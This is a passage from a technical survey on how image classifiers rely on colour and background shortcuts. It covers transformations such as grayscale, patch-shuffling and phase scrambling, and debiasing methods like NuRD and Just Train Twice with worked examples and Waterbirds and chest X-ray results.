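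The drop in accuracy does not measure how much information is lost, as Hooker and colleagues found with blanked-out pixels. The network trained from scratch scored 16.9% on grey flowers, but the pretrained one, with the same architecture, scored 64.8%. *The Shape of Events* has similar evidence for ImageNet, where an ordinary ResNet-34 fell from 73.90% to 62.45% when the images turned grey. Another ResNet-34, trained partly to imitate a network that had learned from grey images, scored 74.60% in colour and 69.51% in grey. At least seven of the ordinary network's eleven lost points could therefore be recovered.

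Grayscale and channel swapping can also give different impressions of how much the same network relies on colour. Singh and colleagues trained one set of networks on images with randomly altered colours and channel orders, then on the originals. On birds, the resulting network scored 71.5% in the original colours, 69.9% in swapped colours and 45.4% in grey. The network may have used contrasts between colours, such as a red patch on a dark wing, which usually remain after a swap but can disappear in grey. Swapped images were also more familiar to the network than grey ones, because it had seen them in training.

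*The Shape of Events* found that networks with a stronger shape bias did not consistently depend less on colour. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape among the cue-conflict images that a network labels by either cue. Training on pictures repainted in the style of paintings raised the shape bias of a ResNet-34 from 0.21 to 0.43, but its accuracy on grey images, 62.53%, was almost the same as the ordinary network's. Adversarial training, which uses images with tiny changes designed to cause errors, gave the highest shape bias, 0.57, but accuracy fell from 66.02% in colour to 49.50% in grey.

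Researchers still use the test by Singh and colleagues. *A Robust Deep Learning Framework for Prominence Detection through Composite Feature Representations* (2026) tested a detector of solar prominences for colour bias by permuting the channels of 15 images. It also copied one channel at a time into all three, which is another way to make a grey image.

### Tests of vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and a written question and answer in text. *ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 of them, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash. One experiment used grayscale versions of the images for ten tasks whose questions involve colour, such as counting the objects of a given colour. On most tasks, most models did worse, as expected. They tended to do better on grayscale images at comparing colours in optical illusions and finding camouflaged animals, where colour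 is misleading. These results show that the models use colour when a question calls for it, but not whether they need it to recognise objects.

Another part of the benchmark tests whether recolouring an image changes a model's answers. Liang and colleagues chose 493 images with questions whose answers do not depend on colour. They made nine recoloured versions of each by rotating the hue by 90, 180 or 270 degrees in the whole image, in the object the question asked about or in the largest unrelated region. A model counted as robust on an image only if it answered correctly for the original and all nine versions. Robustness ranged from 38.7% of images for the smallest model to 86.2% for one with 78 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 46.2%, or 69.9% when it reasoned step by step.

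This strict measure mixes sensitivity to colour with ordinary errors. A model that answered each version correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would score only 60% even if colour had no effect on its answers.

Recoloured objects can also show whether a model's answer comes from the picture or from what it has learned about the object. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) changed the hue of 575 objects, kept their texture and shading, and asked three models two kinds of question. When asked the colour of a recoloured object, such as a blue strawberry, the models gave the visible colour 82–84% of the time. When asked what colour most strawberries are, for example, they were right 84–87% of the time if the picture showed a normal one but only 38–47% if it showed a recoloured one, so the visible colour often overrode what they had learned.

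Later work finds similar effects where colour should be irrelevant. *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (2026) found that recolouring a few emotionally charged words in an image of text shifted models' judgements of whether the text was positive or negative. Telling models to ignore colour may not help much. *Mutual Colormap Dependence* (2026) found that repeating this instruction had no consistent effect on answers about recoloured biomedical images.

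If a model's answer stays the same when the image is converted to grayscale, the result is harder to interpret than if the answer changes. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which uses grayscale as one of several controls on twelve benchmarks, warns that the model may still be using information that remains in the grey image.

### Keeping the colour and destroying the rest

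To find out what colour alone can predict, researchers have to remove shape and texture. The most drastic way is to replace every pixel with the image's mean colour, which leaves only three numbers, the average red, green and blue values.

To study differences between three large collections of web images, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, trained a CNN to identify which collection an image came from. It was right 82.0% of the time on intact images and 48.5% when given only each image's mean colour, against 33.3% for guessing. Shuffling all the pixels at random, which keeps the full distribution of colours, gave 52.2%. One collection was much darker than the other two, so much of the signal in the mean colours was brightness, which converting the images to grayscale would not have removed.

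*Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) trained CNNs on six datasets. With pixel-shuffled images, accuracy was above chance on most of the datasets but not on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The study treats accuracy above chance as a sign of bias in the dataset, but that inference needs outside knowledge because colour may be legitimate evidence for some classes.

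Phase scrambling is a gentler method. It starts by applying the Fourier transform to each colour channel $c$. Each of the resulting waves has an amplitude $A_c$, which is its strength, and a phase $\phi_c$, which determines where its crests fall. Contours appear where the crests of many waves line up. The program adds a random angle $\theta$ to each phase,

$$A_c(u,v)\,e^{i\phi_c(u,v)} \;\longrightarrow\; A_c(u,v)\,e^{i(\phi_c(u,v)+\theta(u,v))},$$

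where $u$ and $v$ identify the wave, and then inverts the transform to get an image again. The waves no longer line up, so the picture becomes a cloudy pattern in similar colours. Leaving the constant term alone preserves the mean colour. Using the same $\theta$ for all three channels preserves the relations between them, without which new colours would appear.

Ge and colleagues used phase scrambling to isolate colour. In general, this method preserves the mean and variance of each channel but not the full distribution of pixel colours, although they write that it does. For example, a picture that is half black and half white has just two pixel values, but after scrambling it contains many shades of grey. Scrambling also preserves the amplitudes, which carry some information about texture because they measure how much fine and coarse detail the image contains.

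Ge and colleagues trained a small CNN on phase-scrambled objects. It reached 82% on 17 classes chosen because colour seemed to define them, and 71% on the 12 classes chosen for shape. Some of that accuracy may come from the amplitudes. They got worse results with colour histograms, which keep only the distribution of colours. Burgert and colleagues tested an already trained ResNet-50 on images with only colour left, made by shuffling patches and smoothing away texture, and it lost almost all its accuracy. That network had learned from intact images, so this result does not contradict the finding that a network trained on colour alone can do well.

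Another approach leaves the image intact and restricts the network, as BagNets do for shape. Mütze and colleagues trained networks with 1 × 1 filters to classify each pixel, for example as road or sky, from that pixel alone, without access to shape or texture. They also trained some networks on only the grey value of each pixel and others on only its hue and saturation.

### Combining transformations

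Converting an image to grayscale removes colour but keeps shape, texture and brightness. It therefore measures the contribution of colour only indirectly, as the accuracy a network loses when colour is missing.

Whether grayscale images are suitable for training a biased model depends on whether colour is the legitimate evidence or the nuisance. Suppose a classifier has to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, and most of the training pictures of ripe tomatoes come from shops. Colour is the legitimate evidence and the shop is the nuisance, so grayscale can serve as a semantic corruption because it hides the ripeness and leaves the shop. If the nuisance is instead a colour tint, grayscale removes the tint and keeps the object. The biased model would then have to learn from images that keep the tint but lose the object, such as images reduced to their mean colour.

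Even where grayscale is the right choice, differences in brightness can reveal the class. With bananas instead of tomatoes, ripe yellow fruit might have a grey value near 226 and unripe green fruit one near 76, so the biased model could still recognise ripeness.

Patch-shuffling has a similar limitation, because a shuffled colour image keeps both texture and colour. A network that recognises a shuffled flamingo may be using the texture of its feathers or just their pink colour. Isolating texture requires both shuffling the image and converting it to grayscale. The order doesn't matter, because grayscale conversion changes each pixel separately and shuffling only moves pixels. After both steps, the image still contains small parts of the object and differences in brightness.

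The table lists what each transformation leaves. Like Mütze and colleagues, it separates brightness from hue and saturation.

| Transformation | Shape | Texture | Hue and saturation | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale | Kept, except edges between equally bright colours | Kept, with the same exception | Removed | Kept |
| Grayscale with histogram equalisation | As for grayscale | Kept, with altered contrast | Removed | Only the order from dark to light within an image |
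| Channel swapping | Kept | Kept | Hue changed, saturation kept | Changed |
| Mean colour | Removed | Removed | Average only | Average only |
| Pixel-shuffling | Removed | Removed | Distribution kept | Distribution kept |
| Phase scrambling | Removed | Amount of fine and coarse detail kept | Mean and variance of each channel kept | Mean and variance kept |
| Patch-shuffling | Only parts smaller than a patch | Kept within patches | Kept | Kept |
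| Patch-shuffling and grayscale | Only parts smaller than a patch | Kept within patches | Removed | Kept |

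## Using corrupted images to train a model of the bias

Puli and colleagues developed a theory of when a biased model trained on corrupted images can correct a second model, and showed that several existing correction methods can use such a model.

### Why training data alone are not enough

The theory concerns a family of settings that differ only in $p_D(z \mid y)$, the relation between the nuisance $z$ and the label $y$. It assumes that the semantic features $x^*$ are an unknown function of the image $x$, and that $x^*$ and $z$ together contain all the information in the image about the label.

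The proof that training data alone are not enough, even under these assumptions, uses "images" made of two numbers, each either 1 or −1. The label is also 1 or −1, with equal probability. The semantic feature $x^*$ equals the label 90% of the time in every setting, and the nuisance $z$ equals the label with a probability $\rho$ that varies between settings. The image is $(x^*, z)$ in one family and $(z, x^*)$ in the other.

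When $\rho = 0.9$, both families produce the same data, in which each number matches the label 90% of the time. An algorithm trained on these data must choose one of 16 possible rules for predicting the label, and Puli and colleagues checked them all. In the first family, only predicting that the label equals the first number beats chance at both $\rho = 0$ and $\rho = 1$. But the first number is the nuisance in the second family, so this rule is always wrong there at $\rho = 0$, and therefore no rule beats chance throughout both families.

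*ZIN* (2022) similarly proves that a different process with different invariant features could have generated the same inputs and labels. In its experiment, a standard method could still find the right feature when given the environment each example came from.

### Weights that separate the label from the nuisance

Suppose first that somebody has recorded the nuisance for every training image. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, define a nuisance-randomised distribution, in which the label and the nuisance are independent:

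$$p_{\perp}(y, z, x) = p(y)\,p_{tr}(z)\,p(x \mid y, z).$$

The subscript *tr* stands for the training data, whose own distribution is $p_{tr}(z)\,p_{tr}(y \mid z)\,p(x \mid y, z)$. Dividing the first by the second gives a weight for each image,

$$w = \frac{p(y)}{p_{tr}(y \mid z)}.$$

Training on the nuisance-randomised distribution therefore requires no new pictures. The program multiplies the loss on each existing picture by its weight.

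A dataset might have 100 waterbirds and 100 landbirds, with 90 of each on their usual background. A waterbird on water has a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and a waterbird on land has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The 90 common waterbirds then count as 50, and so do the 10 rare ones. The same holds for landbirds, so a water background is now equally likely to come with either kind of bird and no longer helps to predict the label.

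This makes training depend heavily on a few pictures. The 100 waterbirds have an effective sample size of only 36 under a standard formula for weighted samples, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) warns that reweighting can make training unstable when a few examples have very large weights, and supplements reweighting with newly generated examples for the rare groups.

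### What the corruption has to remove and keep

Usually nobody has recorded the nuisance, so a damaged image takes its place. Write $T(x, \delta)$ for the damaged image, where $\delta$ is the randomness in the damage, such as the order of the shuffled patches. $T$ is a semantic corruption if, in every setting of the family,

$$T(x, \delta) \perp x^* \mid z,$$

which means that the damaged image and the semantic features are independent once the nuisance is known. It follows that the damaged image adds nothing about the label either, so $p_{tr}(y \mid T, z) = p_{tr}(y \mid z)$.

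The definition doesn't require the nuisance to survive, and a picture replaced by random noise satisfies it. A useful corruption must also meet a second condition, $y \perp z \mid T(x, \delta)$. This means that the original background has nothing to add about the label once the damaged image is known. When both conditions hold,

$$p_{tr}(y \mid T) = p_{tr}(y \mid T, z) = p_{tr}(y \mid z),$$

so a biased model trained on damaged images can give the same probabilities, and hence the same weights, as one trained on the nuisance itself.

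For corruptions that fall short of this, Proposition 1 in the paper limits the resulting error. Let $p_T$ be the distribution obtained with the weights $p(y)/p_{tr}(y \mid T)$. Define $\epsilon$ and $m$ by

$$\epsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(p_{tr}(y \mid T) - p_{tr}(y \mid z)\right)^2\right], \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[p_{tr}(y \mid T)^{-2}\right] \le m^2,$$

where both averages are over the nuisance-randomised distribution and the randomness in the damage. $\epsilon$ measures how far the probabilities based on the damaged image are from those based on the nuisance. $m$ is large when the damaged image makes the true label seem very unlikely, which leads to very large weights. The proposition states that

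$$\lVert p_{\perp}(y, x) - p_T(y, x) \rVert_1 \le m\epsilon.$$

The left side is the $L_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all labels and images. It is 0 for identical distributions and can't exceed 2.

The proof compares the two weights, whose difference contains $1/a - 1/b = (b-a)/(ab)$, where $a = p_{tr}(y \mid z)$ and $b = p_{tr}(y \mid T)$. The factor $1/a$ converts the training distribution into the nuisance-randomised one, leaving the average of $|b-a|/b$. This average is at most $m\epsilon$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

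The correction weakens quickly when the corruption also changes how the background looks. Suppose a corruption hides the bird completely but, in one picture out of eight, also makes water look like land or land look like water. The visible background then matches the bird 80% of the time instead of 90%, so the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Because some backgrounds look wrong, some common birds get the large weight and some rare ones get the small weight. The share of the rare birds rises from 10% to only 23%, well short of 50%. The $L_1$ distance is 0.55, and the bound is 3.64 × 0.26 = 0.96.

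Nobody can calculate $\epsilon$ without labels for the nuisance, so the bound cannot certify a corruption in practice.

### An example with three numbers

Puli and colleagues constructed a case in which shuffling meets both conditions exactly. The label is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the nuisance $z$ comes from a normal distribution with mean $Dy$ and variance 1. The number $D$ differs between settings. The image consists of three numbers, and the label determines which of them has its sign reversed:

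| Label | Image |
|---|---|
| 1 | (−z, z, z) |
| 2 | (z, −z, z) |
| 3 | (z, z, −z) |

The semantic feature is the position of the reversed number. Finding it requires comparing the numbers, much as recognising a bird's outline requires comparing parts of a picture. For example, the label is 1 if the second and third numbers have the same sign. The nuisance doesn't depend on the order, since the three numbers always add up to $z$.

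The image with label 1 and $z = 2$ is (−2, 2, 2). Shuffling turns it into (−2, 2, 2), (2, −2, 2) or (2, 2, −2), each with probability 1/3. The images with labels 2 and 3 and the same $z$ turn into the same three results with the same probabilities, so the shuffled image gives no information about the label beyond what $z$ gives. But its numbers still add up to 2, so the nuisance is fully preserved and $\epsilon = 0$.

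A biased model trained on the shuffled images can only use $z$. In a setting with $D = 1$, the nuisance is centred on 1, 2 and 3 for the three labels. A sum of 2 gives label 2 a probability of 45% and labels 1 and 3 a probability of 27% each, so an image with this sum has a weight of 0.74 if its label is 2 and 1.22 otherwise. In a setting with $D = -1$, the same sum gives label 1 a probability of 97%. A model that relied on the sum would fail when moved from one setting to the other, but the position of the reversed sign identifies the label in both.

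In a second example from the paper, the image is two numbers of equal size, each positive or negative, and the label depends on whether their signs differ. Masking works here because replacing the first number with 0 makes it impossible to compare the signs, but the size of the second number still shows the nuisance.

### Reweighting with NuRD

Nuisance-Randomized Distillation (NuRD), the method in the 2021 paper, uses the weights directly. With a semantic corruption, it works as follows:

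1. Train a biased model to predict the label from the damaged images.
2. For each training image, divide the overall frequency of its label by the probability that the biased model gives that label.
3. Train the second model on the intact images, multiplying each image's loss by this weight.

The second model thus minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(y_i)}{\hat{p}(y_i \mid T(x_i))}\;\ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)),$$

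where $\hat{p}$ is the biased model's estimate.

In their original experiments, Puli and colleagues trained the biased model on the edges of each picture. For Waterbirds, whose images were 224 pixels wide, they used the pixels outside a central square 196 pixels wide. For chest X-rays, they used the border outside the lungs, which contains no sign of pneumonia but can indicate which hospital or scanner produced the image. The later paper treats this as a form of semantic corruption because it masks the region that contains the object.

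The original method also has a distillation step to deal with features that mix the label and the nuisance. Suppose an image contains two measurements, $x_1 = y - z$ and $x_2 = y + z$, each with some noise. Even when $y$ and $z$ are independent, $x_1$ helps to predict the label, but its relation to the label changes when the relation between $y$ and $z$ does. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ avoids this problem because $z$ cancels out. To learn such a representation, NuRD penalises any remaining dependence on the nuisance. Puli and colleagues omit the penalty when they use semantic corruptions. A program computes the corrupted image from the intact one, so the corrupted image adds no information about the label once the intact image is known. The condition the penalty enforces therefore already holds, and the distillation step reduces to weighted ordinary training.

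The biased model's probabilities must be accurate, but a large neural network can memorise its training images and give every correct label a probability of 1. With balanced classes, every weight is then 0.5, so the weighting has no effect. NuRD avoids this by cross-fitting. It splits the training set into several parts and calculates the weights for each part with a biased model trained on the others.

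Overconfidence has the opposite effect. Suppose the background predicts the bird 90% of the time but the biased model gives a probability of 99%. The weights become 0.5/0.99 = 0.51 and 0.5/0.01 = 50, so the 90 common waterbirds count as 45 and the 10 rare ones as 500. The second model would then learn that water indicates a landbird. The 2021 paper notes that deep networks tend to give probabilities that are too high and suggests correcting them with ensembles or special loss functions.

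### Upweighting mistakes with Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use only the first model's mistakes. Their method, JTT, trains an identification model in the ordinary way for a limited number of steps. It then collects the training images that this model gets wrong into an error set $E$ and trains a second model from the start on

$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell(\theta; (x,y)) \; + \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell(\theta; (x,y)).$$

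The program includes each picture in the error set $\lambda$ times and every other picture once. With $\lambda = 1$, this is ordinary training. Training of the identification model has to stop early because the model would eventually fit every picture and leave the error set empty.

If the identification model used only the background, the error set in the example above would contain exactly the 10 rare waterbirds and 10 rare landbirds. Setting $\lambda = 9$ would make the rare birds count as much as the common ones. JTT uses only whether a prediction is right or wrong, so overconfidence doesn't affect it. But JTT has no formula for $\lambda$. Liu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ and the stopping point by testing the second model on a validation set with labelled backgrounds, so somebody still has to identify the nuisance in some of the pictures.

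An ordinary identification model is only partly biased. On the original Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), but these made up only 19% of the set. The group sizes and the other figures in the paper imply that about half of the error set was waterbirds on water, where the background gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that this happened because waterbirds are less than a quarter of the training set. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy by six percentage points, so upweighting them was useful.

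Puli and colleagues train the identification model on damaged images and the second model on intact ones, as before. They do this because a model trained on intact images may also use the bird, so some of its errors come from birds that are hard to recognise. Upweighting those errors changes how the semantic features relate to the label in the training data, although that relation stays the same at test time.

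Later methods still use a first model's errors. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) compares its method with Automatic Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the final layer of an ordinary network and weights the images by that network's prediction errors. Other work tries to make the first model more biased. According to *Diffusing DeBias* (2025), the few training images that contradict the shortcut interfere with such a model, which may memorise them. The paper's method therefore generates synthetic images that follow the shortcut and trains the model on them.

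### Product of experts and debiased focal loss

*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) develops two methods for language tasks. In one task, a model classifies whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In some datasets, words such as "nobody" in the second sentence are a strong sign of contradiction, so the biased model receives only that sentence. For images, the biased model in Puli and colleagues' framework would receive the corrupted image.

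Both methods train the biased model and the main model together, then discard the biased one. The biased model's loss does not update any parts the two models share, because the main model could otherwise learn the shortcut through them.

The first method is a product of experts, an idea that *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) traces to Geoffrey Hinton in 2000. It multiplies the two models' probabilities for each class $k$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

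$$p_C(k) = \frac{p_B(k)\,p_M(k)}{\sum_j p_B(j)\,p_M(j)},$$

where $B$ stands for the biased model, $M$ for the main model and $C$ for the combination. The main model then learns by minimising $-\log p_C(y)$. (The formula in the appendix by Puli and colleagues omits the denominator. Without it, the loss would split into two separate parts, and the biased model would have no effect on the main one.)

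The assumptions about the family of settings explain why this can work. For a given label, the semantic features and the nuisance are independent, so

$$p(y \mid x^*, z) \propto \frac{p(y \mid x^*)\;p(y \mid z)}{p(y)}.$$

If all classes are equally common, $p(y)$ is constant and drops out. When the biased model outputs $p(y \mid z)$, the loss is lowest if the main model outputs $p(y \mid x^*)$, the prediction based on the semantic features alone.

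The effect is already visible at the start of training, when the main model gives both kinds of bird a probability of 0.5. For a waterbird on water, the biased model and the combination both give the correct label a probability of 0.9. With two classes, the size of the correction to the main model is proportional to $1 - p_C(y)$, which is 0.1 for a waterbird on water and 0.9 for a waterbird on land. The 90 common birds therefore have the same total influence as the 10 rare ones, since $90 \times 0.1 = 10 \times 0.9 = 9$.

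The second method, debiased focal loss, uses the biased model's probability as a weight on the main model's loss:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - p_B(y_i)\right)^{\gamma}\log p_M(y_i).$$

(The original paper omits the minus sign, which *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* restores.) A picture that the biased model labels correctly with high confidence gets little weight. With $\gamma = 0$ the method is ordinary training, and larger values reduce the weight of such pictures further.

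The table compares all the methods on the 100 waterbirds, assuming that the biased model has learned exactly how often the background matches the bird. The weights for the product of experts apply only at the start of training.

| Method | Weight of a common bird | Weight of a rare bird | Total for 90 common birds | Total for 10 rare birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 90 | 10 |
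| NuRD | 0.56 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| JTT, λ = 9 | 1 | 9 | 90 | 90 |
| Product of experts | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 8.1 |

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used $\gamma = 2$ in all their experiments. In this example, that value overcorrects, because the rare birds make up 90% of the total and the background now predicts the wrong bird. A value of 1 would balance the two groups. The focal loss therefore reduces the shortcut's influence but, unlike NuRD, does not aim to make the label and nuisance independent.

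### When the corruption removes too much or too little

A corruption can fail by destroying the nuisance along with the semantic features. Puli and colleagues give the example of dogs that often appear in pictures of cows. The dog is a nuisance, but shuffling the patches breaks up its shape as well as the cow's. If nothing useful is left, the best a biased model can do is report how common each label is, so that $p(y \mid T) = p(y)$. Every NuRD weight is then

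$$\frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid T)} = \frac{p(y)}{p(y)} = 1,$$

and the second model learns the shortcut just as it would in ordinary training.

The corruption can also leave the semantic features intact. The biased model can then recognise the bird and give nearly every correct label a probability close to 1. With balanced classes, every weight is about 0.5/1 = 0.5. Halving the loss on every picture does not change which model has the lowest average loss, so the weighting again has the same effect as ordinary training. When Puli and colleagues trained NuRD's biased model on intact Waterbirds pictures, the second model scored below 70%, close to the 68% of ordinary training.

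The other methods do not all fail in the same way. The table follows from their formulas, for two equally common classes.

| Method | Nothing useful survives | The semantic features survive |
|---|---|---|
| NuRD | All weights are 1, as in ordinary training | All weights are about 0.5, equivalent to ordinary training |
| JTT | The error set is arbitrary and may contain one whole class | The error set is almost empty, so training is nearly ordinary |
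| Product of experts | The biased model has no effect | The main model gets almost no training signal |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | All weights are 0.25, equivalent to ordinary training | All weights are close to 0, so the main model learns very slowly |

JTT can therefore do worse than ordinary training when the damaged images contain no information. If the identification model labels every picture "landbird", the error set contains all the waterbirds, and a large $\lambda$ then pushes the second model towards labelling landbirds as waterbirds. Puli and colleagues note that users can guard against this by including the original JTT among the options they compare on the validation set.

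A corruption that leaves only some of the semantic features can do more harm than one that leaves them all. Suppose 80% of waterbirds have pale plumage and 80% of landbirds have dark plumage, whatever the background. A badly chosen corruption hides the background and the bird's outline but leaves the colour of the plumage. The biased model learns to use plumage, so a pale waterbird gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and a dark one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Out of 100 waterbirds, the 80 pale ones and the 20 dark ones then each count as 50. Plumage no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, so the second model loses a reliable cue. Because the plumage proportions are the same on every background, the weights leave the background's 90% match unchanged, and the second model keeps the shortcut.

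If the corrupted images keep the background as well as the plumage, the weights remove the influence of both. The second model then has to rely on features the corruption destroyed, such as the bird's outline. Its predictions may still be good, but they will be less accurate than if it could also use plumage.

To guard against such errors, Puli and colleagues choose the patch size as they do other training settings, by comparing results on validation data. For JTT, those data include background labels, which can show when a corruption works poorly. NuRD uses held-out pictures from the training distribution and reweights them to separate the label from the nuisance. If those weights come from the biased model, its errors can also distort the choice of patch size.

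## How well correction with a biased model works

Puli and colleagues tested their semantic corruptions on Waterbirds and on chest X-rays. Besides patch-shuffling, they tried masking, which blanks a square in the centre of the image; frequency filtering, which removes the lowest frequencies from the Fourier transform; and intensity filtering, which blanks pixels above a brightness threshold. They also trained biased models on random crops and on images with Gaussian noise, which adds a random number to every pixel value. They included these two as baselines because neither is meant to remove the semantic features.

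The table shows the second model's accuracy, in percent. The two NURD columns use test sets that reverse the relation between nuisance and label. The JTT column uses the original Waterbirds dataset and shows the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

| What the biased model learned from | NURD, Waterbirds | NURD, enlarged hearts | JTT, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biased model (ordinary training) | 68.0 | 65.3 | 72.0 |
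| The nuisance itself | 87.2 | 81.7 | not tested |
| Intact images | below 70 | not tested | 86.5 |
| Patch-shuffling | 86.9 | 77.0 | 89.0 |
| Masking | 86.9 | 78.7 | 88.2 |
| Frequency filtering | 83.5 | 76.0 | 87.2 |
| Intensity filtering | 86.9 | 71.0 | 87.0 |
| Random crops | 73.7 | 59.9 | 75.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 82.0 | 69.0 | 71.0 |

### Waterbirds and chest X-rays

On Waterbirds, NURD with patch-shuffling did almost as well as NURD given the true background of every training picture. The two differed by 0.3 points, well within their standard errors of about one point each over ten runs. So on this dataset, shuffled images could replace the background labels with almost no loss in performance.

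The X-rays came from two collections, CheXpert and MIMIC, recorded at different hospitals. In the training data, 90% of the enlarged hearts came from MIMIC and 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert. Patch-shuffling closed 71% of the gap between ordinary training and NURD with the hospital known, and masking the heart closed 82%. Puli and colleagues chose enlarged hearts over pneumonia, the condition in NURD's original experiments, because NURD did poorly on pneumonia even with the hospital known, a problem that a better corruption would not solve.

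JTT's improvement from 86.5% to 89.0% is harder to judge because the paper gives no error estimates for it. Training details can also change worst-group accuracy by more than this 2.5-point gain. For example, ordinary training scored 72.0% in this paper but 60.0% in the experiment by Sagawa and colleagues.

A version of Waterbirds with a weaker shortcut, where the background matched the bird only 75% of the time, gives better evidence. Ordinary training scored 76.1%, the original JTT 78.6%, and JTT with patch-shuffling 84.6%. When the shortcut is weak, a network trained on intact pictures is less likely to rely on the background, so its errors are less useful for finding the images where the background doesn't match the bird.

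Masking also worked with several nuisances at once. In one experiment, each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the middle, surrounded by coloured squares. The digit gave the right label 75% of the time, and the colours usually corresponded to the digit in training but were random in the test images. Ordinary training scored 51.7%, close to chance, while NURD with the digit masked scored 71.1%.

Puli and colleagues tested the product of experts and debiased focal loss only on language, where they shuffled groups of words. On sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts, ordinary training scored 63.6%, the product of experts 66.7% and the focal loss 68.4%. The last two scores are about the same as when the methods were built with knowledge of the shortcuts. It is still unknown whether the two methods work as well with shuffled images.

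### Is it the loss of shape that helps?

NURD failed when its biased model was trained on intact images, so corrupting the images clearly matters. It is less clear that corruption helps because it removes shape.

Puli and colleagues measured how well shuffling hides the bird by making a version of Waterbirds in which the background does not predict the label, so any accuracy above 50% must come from the bird. The table compares these results with the accuracy of the corrected models.

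| Patch size | Bird type predicted from shuffled image | NURD, Waterbirds | NURD, enlarged hearts | JTT, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact image | 86 | below 70 | not tested | 86.5 |
| 56 pixels | 73 | 84.9 | 74.3 | 89.1 |
| 28 pixels | 64 | 82.5 | 74.9 | 88.9 |
| 14 pixels | 58 | 86.9 | 77.0 | 89.0 |
| 7 pixels | 57 | 85.6 | 76.2 | 89.3 |

Shuffling hides the bird, and smaller patches hide more of it, but the corrected models hardly improve as the patches shrink. With 56-pixel patches, a network could still identify the bird 73% of the time, yet NURD scored within a point of its result with 7-pixel patches. One explanation is that the biased model will rely mainly on the background, even if the bird is still partly visible, when the background predicts the label correctly 90% of the time and the damaged bird is much harder to recognise.

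Gaussian noise is a bigger problem for the idea that shape matters most. It moves nothing and cuts no outlines, but it raised NURD's accuracy on Waterbirds from 68.0% to 82.0%. (The paper's full results give 83.9% for the strongest noise, and none of the noise levels listed there scored 82.0%.)

Puli and colleagues explain this by the size of the features. The background covers most of the picture, so a network can average out the noise over many pixels, but a bird's foot covers only a few. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average over $n$ pixels has an error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Their strongest noise had $\sigma = 2$, which is large if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Over a background of 200 × 200 pixels, the error in the average colour would be only 2/200 = 0.01. Over a foot of 5 × 5 pixels, it would be 2/5 = 0.4, enough to hide the foot.

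Noise and shuffling affect shape and texture in opposite ways. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) applied both to cue-conflict images and measured the shape bias of a vision-language model. Noise, which destroys fine texture, raised shape bias to as much as 89.5%, while patch-shuffling lowered it to 8.4%. Since both corruptions help on Waterbirds, keeping texture and destroying shape cannot be the only way to correct this shortcut. The results fit the broader explanation that the corruption must damage the evidence about the bird more than the evidence about the background. Shuffling and noise do this because the bird and the background differ in size, and masking does it because they differ in position.

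The X-rays are better evidence for patch-shuffling in particular, since it scored 77.0% on them and noise scored only 69.0%. A heart is a large, fairly even bright area, so a network can average out the noise over it, just as it can over the background in Waterbirds. Even so, masking the heart worked at least as well as shuffling. A more direct test would measure how well a network can identify the bird and the background separately after each corruption. Puli and colleagues did this only for the bird, and only with patch-shuffling.

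### How much the results depend on validation data

The corrected models don't use background labels in training, but choosing their settings may require some. JTT needs validation pictures with labelled backgrounds. For NURD, Puli and colleagues reweight the validation pictures but do not specify whether the weights come from the true backgrounds or from the biased model. If they come from the true backgrounds, the method still needs some labels, though fewer.

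The choice of patch size matters little. Even the worst of the four sizes beat ordinary training by 14.5 points on Waterbirds and by 9 on the X-rays. But a bad choice of corruption can greatly reduce accuracy. On the X-rays, NURD with intensity filtering scored between 57.1% and 71.0% depending on the threshold, and two of the four thresholds did worse than ordinary training. JTT with Gaussian noise scored 0.0% on the worst group at three of the four noise levels, so it got every picture in at least one group wrong. Users need a way to detect such failures, and accuracy on ordinary validation data may not reveal them because the shortcut still works there.

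Later work has tried to choose settings without these labels. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) selects models by worst-class accuracy, which needs only the ordinary class labels. For Waterbirds, this is the lower of the accuracies on waterbirds and landbirds. The measure can expose the shortcut there because the standard validation set shows each class of bird equally often on both backgrounds. It would be less useful if the validation pictures had the same bias as the training pictures.

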